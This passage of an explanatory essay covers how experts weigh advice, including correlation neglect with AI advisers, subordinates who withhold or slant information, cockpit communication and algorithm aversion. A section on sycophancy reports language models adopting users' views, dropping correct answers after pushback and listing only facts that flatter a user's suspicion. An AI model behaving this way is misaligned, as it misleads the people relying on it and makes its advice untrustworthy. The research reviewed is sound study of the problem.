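Amin and colleagues model what correlation neglect does to someone who takes advice from an AI system, though the mathematics applies equally to a human adviser. They imagine that the expert and the adviser each know some of the relevant facts, all of them equally informative. The overlap coefficient is:

λ = number of facts both know / number of facts the adviser knows

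If the adviser bases his estimate on three facts and the expert already knows two of them, the overlap (λ) is about 0.67, however many other facts she knows. Statistically, λ is the covariance between the errors of the two estimates divided by the variance of the expert's errors.

Let b be the precision of the background knowledge that both have, h the precision of the expert's own information and a that of the adviser's. An expert who neglects the overlap weights each source by its precision, as she should if they were independent. Her expected squared error is then:

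error with advice = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a

The second term is the cost of the overlap. Without the advice, her error is 1/(b + h). Comparing the two shows that advice makes her more accurate only if:

a > (b + h)(2λ − 1)

If less than half of the adviser's information overlaps with the expert's, the right-hand side is negative, so even a poor adviser makes her more accurate. If more than half overlaps, a weak adviser makes her less accurate, because counting the shared information twice hurts her accuracy more than the little he adds improves it.

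If the adviser is strong enough, she would do better to let him decide alone. Amin and colleagues show that this happens when his precision is above:

[h − 2λb + √((h − 2λb)² + 8λh(b + h))] / 4λ

Suppose b and h are both 1 and the overlap is 0.67. Advice improves the expert's estimate only if the adviser's precision is above 0.68. She does better than the adviser working alone, who also has the background knowledge, only if his precision is below about 1.10. The table gives the expected squared error for three advisers, and also includes an expert who allows correctly for the overlap.

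| Adviser's precision | Expert alone | Adviser alone | Expert who double counts | Expert who allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The expert who double counts should ignore the weakest adviser, listen to the middle one and let the strongest decide. The expert who allows for the overlap does best in every row, so all the harm comes from how experts use the advice.

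In this example, combining the expert's and adviser's estimates can beat both only if the overlap is below 0.75. At an overlap of 0.8, advice would start to improve her estimate when the adviser's precision reached 1.2. He would then already be more precise than she is, and his estimate alone would be better than the combination.

An adviser can become more accurate without overlapping less with the expert. Suppose an AI system can draw on a pool of 1,000 facts, 600 of which the expert knows. If it uses 100 of them picked at random, she will know about 60, and if it uses 500, she will know about 300. The system is more accurate with 500 facts, but the overlap, meaning the share of those facts she already knows, is still about 0.6. To lower it, the system would need a new source of facts or would have to concentrate on those she lacks.

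Discounting advice can protect against double counting. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no decisions and add a measure of trust, β. It equals 1 if the person gives the advice its full rational weight and less than 1 if she discounts it. For someone who completely neglects correlation, advice can do harm only if:

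λ > 1 − β/2

If the expert trusts the adviser fully, the advice can do harm once the overlap exceeds 0.5. If she gives the advice a quarter of the rational weight, it can do harm only above 0.875. An expert who discounts a junior colleague with the same file may therefore do better than one who trusts him fully but forgets that they share it. But she will also gain less from an adviser who has new information.

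Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. The estimated overlap was only about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama model. By subject, it was about 0.20 in maths, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

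The workers gave the AI about a quarter of the rational weight. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, but the workers' information overlapped too little with the AI's to tell how well they allowed for this. Their main loss with GPT-4o came from trusting it too little. These workers were not experts, however, and an expert who has studied the same evidence as the AI may have much more information in common with it.

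The workers may also have learned something from seeing the AI's reasons. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. The rule scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the real workers who had GPT-4o, but 1.4 points lower than those who had the weaker Llama model. They suggest that workers could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule couldn't do.

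An expert may not know how good the adviser's information is or how much of it she shares. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that she can still use a machine's advice to guarantee an improvement if its errors are negatively correlated with hers. If it tends to guess too high when she guesses too low, moving partway towards its estimate will cancel part of her error. But two people who rely on the same facts will more often be wrong in the same direction.

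### Testing for side information

Someone can have valuable side information and still be less accurate than an adviser who lacks it. Comparing their average accuracy therefore can't show whether either has something to add. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops a test that can, and applies it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Guidelines recommend assessing these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and sex. The score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

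The data covered 3,617 patients at three American hospitals. Alur and colleagues counted a patient as needing admission if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days. Doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% met this definition, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

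The test for side information works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who are as similar as possible on the nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
3. Count the errors across all the pairs, and repeat the random swapping many times.
4. Check whether the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the swapped versions.

If doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping their decisions between two patients who match on those facts should be as likely to remove an error as to create one. But if doctors can tell which of the two is in more danger, swapping the decisions will usually create errors.

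Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts used in the score. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair usually made no difference to the number of errors, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the 44 swaps that did make a difference, 42 would have increased the number of errors and two would have reduced it. Chance alone would almost never produce this result, so the doctors were very probably using information that the score left out.

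Doctors may still do worse if they override the score whenever they disagree with it, because they may use their extra information well in a few cases but use the nine facts less well than the score does in many others. The extra information may also be something simple that a better algorithm could include. Admitting a patient may also make urgent treatment more likely, which would make the decision to admit look right. A different specialist usually decided on the treatment in these hospitals, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

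Exact matches are hard to find among X-rays because no two images are the same. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead group cases that no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart, then check whether the expert's predictions are related to the outcomes within each group.

For example, suppose half of the patients in such a group have a collapsed lung. The best an algorithm can do is give each patient a 50% chance, which produces an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor diagnoses the condition in half of them and is right 70% of the time, whichever answer she gives. Setting the chance at 70% when she says yes and 30% when she says no lowers the error to 0.21. In general, using the expert's prediction lowers the squared error by at least four times the square of its covariance with the outcome, apart from a small allowance for imperfect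 grouping. The covariance here is 0.1, so the formula gives the same reduction of 0.04.

In a study of chest X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that human judgement could improve on the algorithms for nearly 30% of patients, although the algorithms did at least as well as the doctors on average. Their method can identify these patients in advance, but it can't show whether the doctors had other information about the patients or saw something in the image that the algorithms had failed to learn.

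The method by Guo and colleagues described earlier measures how much information an expert and a machine could each add to the other's judgment. They applied it to chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish the right answer. All five AI models added information to the radiologists' reports, and the reports added information to every model. An expert can therefore have reason to consult a machine about an image even when the expert's own reading contains information the machine's lacks.

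People don't always use the information that a machine adds. Guo and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people tried to identify fake videos. People's own judgements captured about 15% of the information available for the task, and an AI model's predictions captured about 65%. With the model's help, people's answers captured only about 30%. The participants had less information of their own than an expert would, but the predictions they had just seen contained most of what they missed.

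Showing people which parts of the advice are new to them may help. In the crowdsourced experiment mentioned earlier, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices and disguised two of the six facts about each house so that participants couldn't interpret them. Two AI models were almost equally accurate, but only one used the disguised facts. On average, that model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other by 6.0. When the screen also highlighted where the first model had information that people's own estimates tended to lack, the reduction was 6.9 points, compared with 6.0 when participants saw that model's prediction without any explanation. The gain is small, and participants lacked the information only because the experimenters had disguised it.

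## Why subordinates withhold or alter what they know

The hidden-profile experiments showed that facts can go unmentioned in a discussion even when everybody wants to share them. Subordinates may also withhold or change facts because they want a different decision from the one their superior would make, depend on her approval, or fear looking incompetent.

### When interests differ

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender and a receiver who want different things. The sender knows something the receiver needs to know and sends her a message. She then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender faces no penalty for lying and the receiver can't check what he says.

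Suppose a division manager knows how much money a project needs, while his superior knows only that it is between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. She wants to give the project exactly what it needs, but he wants it to get $5,000 more, and she knows this. If she believed his figures, he would add $5,000 to them. She would expect this and subtract $5,000, so he would add more, and she would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

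He can still credibly tell her whether the need is small, medium or large. To exaggerate, he would have to move up a whole category, which would usually get him much more than he wants. The categories work only if a manager whose project falls on the border between two of them doesn't mind which he reports. Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the borders for the case where losses grow with the square of the error. Neighbouring categories must differ in width by four times the gap between what the two people want. If b is that gap as a share of the whole range, the manager can use N categories only if:

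2bN(N − 1) < 1

The table shows the most informative messages possible for three sizes of gap, in thousands of dollars. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Extra the manager wants | Categories he can report | Budgets she sets | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 7, 30 or 73 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 | 15 or 65 | 17.6 |
| 25 | none | 50 | 28.9 |

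The manager loses too, since he would rather have $5,000 too much every time than a budget that may be $27,000 too low, but he can't make himself believed. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that messages take this form, but confirms the theorem.

In this example, the superior would do better to let the manager set the budget. He would always take $5,000 too much, which is less than half of her typical error when she decides after hearing him. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that, in cases like this one, delegating is better than listening and then deciding whenever the manager's message could carry any information. A superior who keeps the final say therefore gets less information, although she may have good reason to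 decide herself if she knows things the manager doesn't.

In *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, Ishida and Shimizu (2016) argue that a better-informed expert can generally learn less from a subordinate. If she knows as much as he does, even a tiny difference in interests stops him from telling her anything, although they may have different evidence.

In a simplified example, a manager knows that his project's need is low, and he wants $10,000 more than his superior would give it after an honest report. If she has no information of her own, an honest report gets him $40,000 and an exaggerated one gets him $80,000, so honesty brings him closer to the $50,000 he wants. Suppose instead that she has her own information and gives his report less weight, so that exaggerating gets him only $55,000. He is then better off exaggerating. She will expect this and stop believing him when he reports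 a high need, even if the report is true.

An expert's knowledge may make her staff less informative, which would confirm her impression that they have little to tell her. In some models, her expertise doesn't make up for the information she loses. But these models assume that subordinates lie whenever it benefits them. Many people dislike lying or expect their superior to find out eventually, so they will tell her more than the models predict.

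### Saying what the superior already believes

A subordinate who doesn't care which decision his superior makes may still care what she thinks of him. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how this can arise when a firm simply tries to make people work hard. The firm wants a worker to investigate a question but can't observe how carefully he does it, and his supervisor can only judge his report by comparing it with her own opinion. Rewarding agreement gives him a reason to investigate, because careful work is more likely to match what she has found, but it also gives him a reason to work out what she thinks and report that.

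For example, a supervisor's first impression is right 70% of the time, and a worker who investigates is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, and she rewards him when they agree. If he doesn't know her view, an honest report matches it 62% of the time, which is better than the 50% he would get by guessing, so he investigates and tells the truth. But if he knows her view, he can repeat it and collect the reward every time. Even a rumour about her view is enough to make him abandon his own evidence if the rumour is right more than 62% of the time.

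If she then takes his agreement as independent evidence, she will raise her confidence from 70% to about 90%, even though his report contains only her own opinion. This is an extreme case of the double counting described in the previous section. She would have little reason to suspect him, because a good adviser would also agree with her most of the time.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that the problem is likely to make decisions more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. That answers Prendergast's theoretical claim, but in many jobs a superior's approval affects promotions and assignments that no contract covers.

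Advisers may also tell a superior what she wants to hear so that she makes a decent decision. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who agrees with his superior about which projects are best but doesn't take into account what she could gain by rejecting them all. She may reject everything if he recommends an unusual project, so he sometimes recommends one that looks better to her, even when both of them would gain more from another. As a result, an expert known for rejecting unusual proposals may never be shown the good ones.

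In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, advisers tended to recommend whatever the decision maker already favoured, even when everyone knew the advisers were unbiased. Decision makers partly allowed for this by discounting such recommendations. Removing the conflict of interest therefore did not by itself make the advice honest, though disclosing advisers' incentives could improve communication.

### The fear of looking incompetent

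Economists have also modelled advisers who want to seem competent. A competent adviser is usually right, and the expected answer is usually correct, so an adviser who gives a surprising answer is more likely to be incompetent. He may therefore move his advice towards the expected answer, and his superior will seldom hear the surprising facts that would be most useful to her.

The argument assumes that listeners judge advisers in this way and go back to those they rate highly. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested this with 307 participants. In the simplest version, participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar with seven green balls and three blue ones. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect, always naming the right colour, or defective, naming it half the time. Participants received its advice free for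 the first ball, then chose whether to buy its advice for a second. They didn't learn whether the first advice was correct until after both guesses.

A perfect adviser says green 70% of the time and a defective one 50%. If the adviser says green, the chance that it is perfect is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. If it says blue, the chance is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38%. Participants should have bought more advice only from an adviser that had said green. A human adviser who had seen a blue ball and wanted more business would have been tempted to say green.

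Participants were about as likely to buy more advice after hearing blue as after hearing green. When Bregolin and colleagues asked some of them to estimate the chance that the adviser was perfect, the average estimate was only 4.8 percentage points higher after green, rather than about 20. Just under half didn't change their estimate. Those who rated their adviser more highly weren't more likely to buy its advice either. Depending on the version, between 22% and 34% of participants either bought all the advice they could or never bought any. Many of the others repeated what they had done in the last round if their guess had been right, although each round had a new adviser.

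If real listeners behave like this, a subordinate gains little by hiding a surprising finding. But what he does depends on how he thinks his superior will react. Bregolin and colleagues cite an experiment in which human advisers moved their reports towards the expected answer to improve how others saw them. They also cite a trial in which people rated financial advice more highly when it matched what they already believed. An expert with strong views may react more like those people than like a student guessing the colour of a ball.

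Concern for reputation can also stop advisers from admitting ignorance. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models experts who face questions that may have no answer, and finds that even good experts are reluctant to admit they don't know. A superior may then mistake a confident guess for information.

### Distrust of both consistency and revision

When new evidence comes in, a subordinate who has already given an opinion has the further problem that changing his advice makes him seem not to have known what he was talking about, while repeating it may make him look biased. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested both reactions in an experiment with 262 participants at Waseda University in Japan.

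In each pair, an adviser helped a guesser decide whether a hidden pot was blue or red. Three of the pot's five balls matched its colour. In each round, the adviser saw three draws and recommended a colour, then the guesser guessed. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, so the adviser's evidence built up. In some versions, the adviser might secretly be biased, earning money whenever the guesser chose a particular colour.

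Both kinds of suspicion have some basis. An honest adviser should change his recommendation only when the evidence has become nearly balanced, so a revision means he can't be very sure. A biased adviser would always say the same thing, so repetition is some evidence of bias. But most guessers saw no draws themselves, and their adviser might be honest, so following him was still their best choice in every round.

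When the adviser might be biased, these guesses matched the recommendation only about 75% of the time. Guessers were less likely to follow advice that had just changed, or that had stayed the same for longer. When they knew the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer put them off, but they still distrusted revisions. Oddly, guessers whose adviser changed his mind more often were more inclined to think him honest, even though they were less likely to follow revised advice.

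Honest human advisers revised their recommendations too often, changing them 3.7 times on average in the first ten rounds, compared with 2.6 times for honest computer advisers that used all the evidence. Almost 90% of the human advisers' recommendations matched the majority of the latest three draws. A superior may therefore have good reason to be wary when a subordinate suddenly changes their mind. Kamijo and colleagues argue that such frequent revision can't explain the distrust of repeated recommendations, because an adviser who follows the latest draws and still keeps giving the same answer has probably seen strong evidence for it.

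Guessers followed computer advisers more often than human ones. Kamijo and colleagues say that resistance to both kinds of advice effectively disappeared when the adviser was a computer, but their results fully support this only when the computer was known to be unbiased. When it might be biased, guessers were still less willing to follow it if it had revised its advice.

In other versions, guessers also saw one draw of their own in each round. This didn't make their guesses less accurate, and it helped them reject wrong recommendations. This is mildly reassuring about informed receivers, but the guessers saw only one draw to the adviser's three, so they knew much less than an expert does.

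### Facts supplied beside the recommendation

A subordinate can influence a decision without saying anything false. In an article on their paper *The Power of Referential Advice*, Callander, Lambert and Matouschek argue that an adviser's power comes from the information supplied with a recommendation, not from the recommendation itself. This information matters even when it adds nothing to what the decision maker knows about the recommended option, because it changes what she believes about the other options.

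Suppose a purchasing manager wants his superior to choose supplier A. She thinks A is acceptable but leans towards B. He tells her, truthfully, that B missed several deliveries last year, and doesn't mention C, which he knows would suit her best. She no longer has a reason to reject A, though she has learned nothing about it. Checking his statements wouldn't help, since they are all true.

In a related model, Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, find that when there are many possible actions and much is unknown, an adviser can use this kind of influence to get exactly the decision he would have made with full authority. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, by contrast, the outcome favours the person being advised.

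Callander and colleagues recommend that a chief executive limit what advisers can tell her and ask for an executive summary instead of a long report. This conflicts with the advice to ask for a subordinate's reasons, which may reveal facts she lacks. A bare recommendation is better if she suspects that he wants a different outcome and is choosing his facts to get it, because it gives him less opportunity to do so. If their interests are close, asking for reasons is better, because a bare recommendation would leave out the side information that makes his advice useful. An expert who already knows the alternatives well is also harder to steer by leaving facts out, since a subordinate's silence about an option works only if she knows little about it.

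### Hints in the cockpit

An aircraft's captain and first officer (the second in command) both want to survive, so a conflict of interest can't explain why a first officer would fail to state a danger clearly.

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm, struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board and four people on the bridge. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the crew had left the engines' anti-ice system off. Ice blocked the probes that fed the engine power gauges, so the gauges showed much more power than the engines were producing.

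The first officer was flying, but the captain could decide to abandon the take-off. As the aircraft gathered speed, the first officer looked at the instruments and said, "That don't seem right, does it?", and then that it wasn't right. The captain said it was and read out the speed. The first officer said he didn't think so, then that maybe it was, then that he didn't know. He never proposed stopping. The Board's list of causes includes the captain's failure to reject the take-off when the first officer pointed out the readings.

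The first officer may have spoken this way out of deference, but he may also have been unsure, since the gauges disagreed and he had only seconds to interpret them. The captain heard the observation but had to work out what it meant for the take-off. He would have had much less to infer if the first officer had said "stop".

Research on larger numbers of crews suggests that rank affects how people speak. In *The Quantitative Study of Communicative Success*, Charlotte Linde (1988) analysed cockpit conversations from accidents and simulator flights. Crew members softened what they said more when speaking to a superior, and the suggestions captains didn't take up were more softened than the ones they did. But people may soften the suggestions they are least sure of, so captains may have had good reason to pass over some of them. Linde also found that crews spoke more directly once they recognised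 an emergency. The greatest risk may therefore come earlier, when one person has noticed a problem and the other hasn't.

In *Error-Challenging Strategies* (2000), Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked pilots what they would say to a colleague in a risky situation. Captains tended to choose commands, and first officers tended to choose hints. Both groups were given the same situations, so this is better evidence that lower rank itself makes people less direct, though the study records only what pilots said they would do.

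Airlines had begun to train crews to speak up before the Potomac accident. In December 1978, a United Airlines aircraft ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The Board found that the other crew members had either not fully grasped how little fuel was left or failed to make the captain understand their concern. It recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and a more participative style for captains. United started a training programme in 1981. This kind of training, now called crew resource management, later spread throughout the industry.

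Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and often behaved differently afterwards, but the studies couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that even a large reduction would be hard to detect, and it would be hard to attribute to the training because aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same period. O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 studies in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008) and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

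Decades of training have not removed the problem. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew at a European airline. Crew members had stayed silent in about half the situations where they might have spoken up, and one common reason was that they didn't want to damage relationships. A captain who has never discouraged anybody may still hear only half of what the crew could have told her. Power may also make her less inclined to listen, as the earlier experiments suggested, so she may miss a concern that a reluctant crew member only hints at.

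### Machines that agree with their users

Language models have no career to protect, but they often adopt their user's opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Training may be partly responsible, because developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The model is then like Prendergast's worker, whose reward depends on the opinion of someone who may be wrong.

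*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy in language models. In early tests, larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones. A later test, SYCON Bench, presses a model over several turns of conversation and records how soon and how often it changes its position. Another test, ELEPHANT, measures whether a model gives too much support to the way users want to see themselves, which matters when people ask for advice about their own conduct.

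Some agreement is harmless, or even useful. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions, but models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed in only 14.7% of cases. The larger figure is therefore a poor measure of how often sycophancy deprives a user of a correct answer. Even so, a rate of about one case in seven is serious for an expert who challenges a model to test it, because the model may abandon a correct answer and she may take the change as confirmation that her objection was right. These figures describe models that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better or worse.

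The definition of sycophancy is also unsettled. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found five main ways of measuring it in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), and warned that it is hard to tell apart from related behaviour. A model that changes its answer after an expert user objects may be flattering her, or it may be treating her objection as evidence, as a good adviser should. To address this, one study cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* compared models with Bayes' rule and found that they move further towards users' beliefs than the rule allows.

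Batzner and colleagues also complain that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes experiments suggesting that users often fail to notice it. After talking to agreeable models, participants held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They rated the agreeable answers as better, were more willing to use the models again, and in one study considered the models less biased. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people follow computer advisers because they don't suspect them of hidden motives. That trust would be misplaced with a sycophantic model, because its advice can be slanted without any motive.

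A model can be sycophantic while stating only facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* treats this as a sampling problem. If an expert suspects that a supplier is unreliable, a model might list five late deliveries and omit 95 punctual ones. Every item on the list is true, but she will be misled if she takes the five as a fair sample. The purchasing manager in the earlier example selected facts to support his own preference. The model's selection is harder for the expert to notice because it supports what she already suspects.

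### Advisers who allow for a client's AI

A human adviser may change his advice because he expects his client to ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who can predict what the assistant will say but doesn't know whether the client will consult it. The client combines her own first estimate with the advice she gets, weighting each by how much she trusts it. She assumes the adviser's figure is his honest estimate.

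Suppose an adviser correctly values a house at $100,000, and the client's first guess is the same. Her AI assistant would estimate $120,000, and there is a 50% chance that she will consult it. She gives the adviser's figure the same weight as her own guess, and the assistant's figure twice that weight. If the adviser honestly says $100,000, she will settle on $100,000 without the assistant and $110,000 with it. To minimise her expected squared error, the adviser would have to recommend $92,000, which would lead her to $96,000 without the assistant and $108,000 with it.

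The adviser in this example has no selfish aim, but he reports a figure he doesn't believe. His adjustment helps the client if she consults the assistant and harms her if she doesn't. In the model, he adjusts more when consultation is more likely. As the client's trust in the assistant rises, his adjustment first grows and then shrinks, because a client who relies almost entirely on the assistant will hardly respond to anything he says. If he knew whether she would consult it, he could bring her to exactly $100,000 in either case.

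The same thing could happen to an expert who checks her staff's recommendations with an AI system. A subordinate who thinks the system's estimates are too high may quietly lower his own, and she would mistake the lowered estimate for his real opinion. If she discovered the habit, she would correct for it, and his figures would become as hard to interpret as those of the manager who wanted a bigger budget. Liu and Sinchaisri leave this out because their client never questions the adviser's motives.

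They also ran an online forecasting experiment with 69 participants. When participants had advice from both a company AI system and a personal one, they gave some weight to each and kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. A simple adjustment assumed that they would ignore that estimate and average the two recommendations. It reduced the average error of their final forecasts but did not remove it. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants didn't try and others tried and failed, so an adviser would have found it hard to predict who had seen it.

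## How much weight experts give to machine advice

The threatened leaders described earlier gave more weight to an algorithm than to an equally good person, perhaps because the algorithm wasn't competing for their jobs. But an expert can seldom question a prediction program as she would a colleague, and she may doubt that it accounts for what is unusual about a particular case. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people give a machine's advice less weight than human judgement that is no better, and algorithm appreciation when they do the opposite. Lay people show both, depending on the task and on what they have seen the machine do, but far fewer studies have recruited experts.

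### Lay people

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the term popular in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In a typical experiment, participants used facts from students' applications to forecast how well they would do on a business degree. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were. Others got this feedback on their own forecasts, on both or on neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

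The model was more accurate on average, so choosing it paid better. Participants without feedback tended to choose it. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen their own forecasts do worse. Learning that an algorithm is right 80% of the time rather than 95% is a good reason to trust it less, but someone who also learns that she is right only 65% of the time should still prefer the algorithm.

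This paper dealt with people who had seen an algorithm fail, but other researchers often cite it as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested the general claim by giving everyone the same advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed from a photograph how heavy a man was, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. They gave this advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it was the average of other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

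People also preferred algorithms when they predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite preference.

In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to have their bonus depend on the algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own. Some apparent aversion to machines may therefore be attachment to one's own view, which also leads people to discount advice from humans.

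People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In another experiment, 671 people were told that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The best weight is 0.5 for advice from one equally good person and close to 1 for a combination of 314 independent guesses, so participants fell further short of the best weight with the algorithm.

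Whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or an expert may matter less when people can see how accurate the adviser is. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects with advice from a language model. Some students thought the advice came from an AI chatbot and others thought it came from an expert, but this made no significant difference to how much weight they gave it. Students learned the right answer after each question, and they gave more weight to advisers that had been right more often. They also gave about six percentage points more weight to advice on subjects they felt uncomfortable with.

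### National-security professionals

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 people recruited online. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph. They also estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The advice on these events was the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament, and the researchers attributed it either to forecasters or to an algorithm.

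The online group gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave both a weight below 0.30, the common figure in experiments on advice. The two groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, while labeling the advice as human or algorithmic made a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The study is therefore better evidence that these professionals discounted advice from either source than that they objected to machines.

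Discounting advice seems to have made the professionals less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate after advice from people, but the online group was more accurate after advice from the algorithm. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because accuracy depended on only three events. For one event, the advice gave a 12% chance that governments would impose cyber sanctions. They imposed them two days before the deadline, so anyone who ignored that advice probably did better. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. For example, all but three of the professionals were men, and the two groups were competing for different prizes.

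Experts may criticise a machine's advice and still use it. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians diagnostic advice about chest X-rays. People had written all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, while physicians with less training in reading X-rays did not. But wrong advice made both groups less accurate, whichever label it carried. Asking these radiologists what they thought of AI would therefore have been a poor way to judge how much it influenced them.

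### What recent reviews conclude

The largest recent review, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people preferred AI to humans by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought AI was more capable and saw no need for the answer to be tailored to an individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age.

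These two conditions are close to the ones that matter for advice in general. Thinking a machine more capable means thinking it more likely to be right. Wanting an answer to fit the individual may reflect a belief that the machine lacks facts about the case. If so, we would expect experts to be especially reluctant to use machines, because they are confident of their own ability and know their cases in detail. The review supports this prediction only indirectly.

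Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which they think is often an artefact of how researchers study the question. The project's website, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, reports smaller effects in more realistic studies. But the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong preference for human advice when people must decide whether to follow it, rather than only judge it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* likewise found that people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

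An average over such different studies can't predict how an expert will treat a particular system. All of these reviews compare machines with people, but an expert usually compares the machine with herself.

### Scores in college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine's score changed real decisions by experts. The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions round. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the applicant was in the top tenth for predicted chance of admission. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and wanted to give officers a rough signal of which applications to read early or look at again.

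Lee and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. The officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model it came from. This let the researchers compare higher and lower scores for similar applicants without deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

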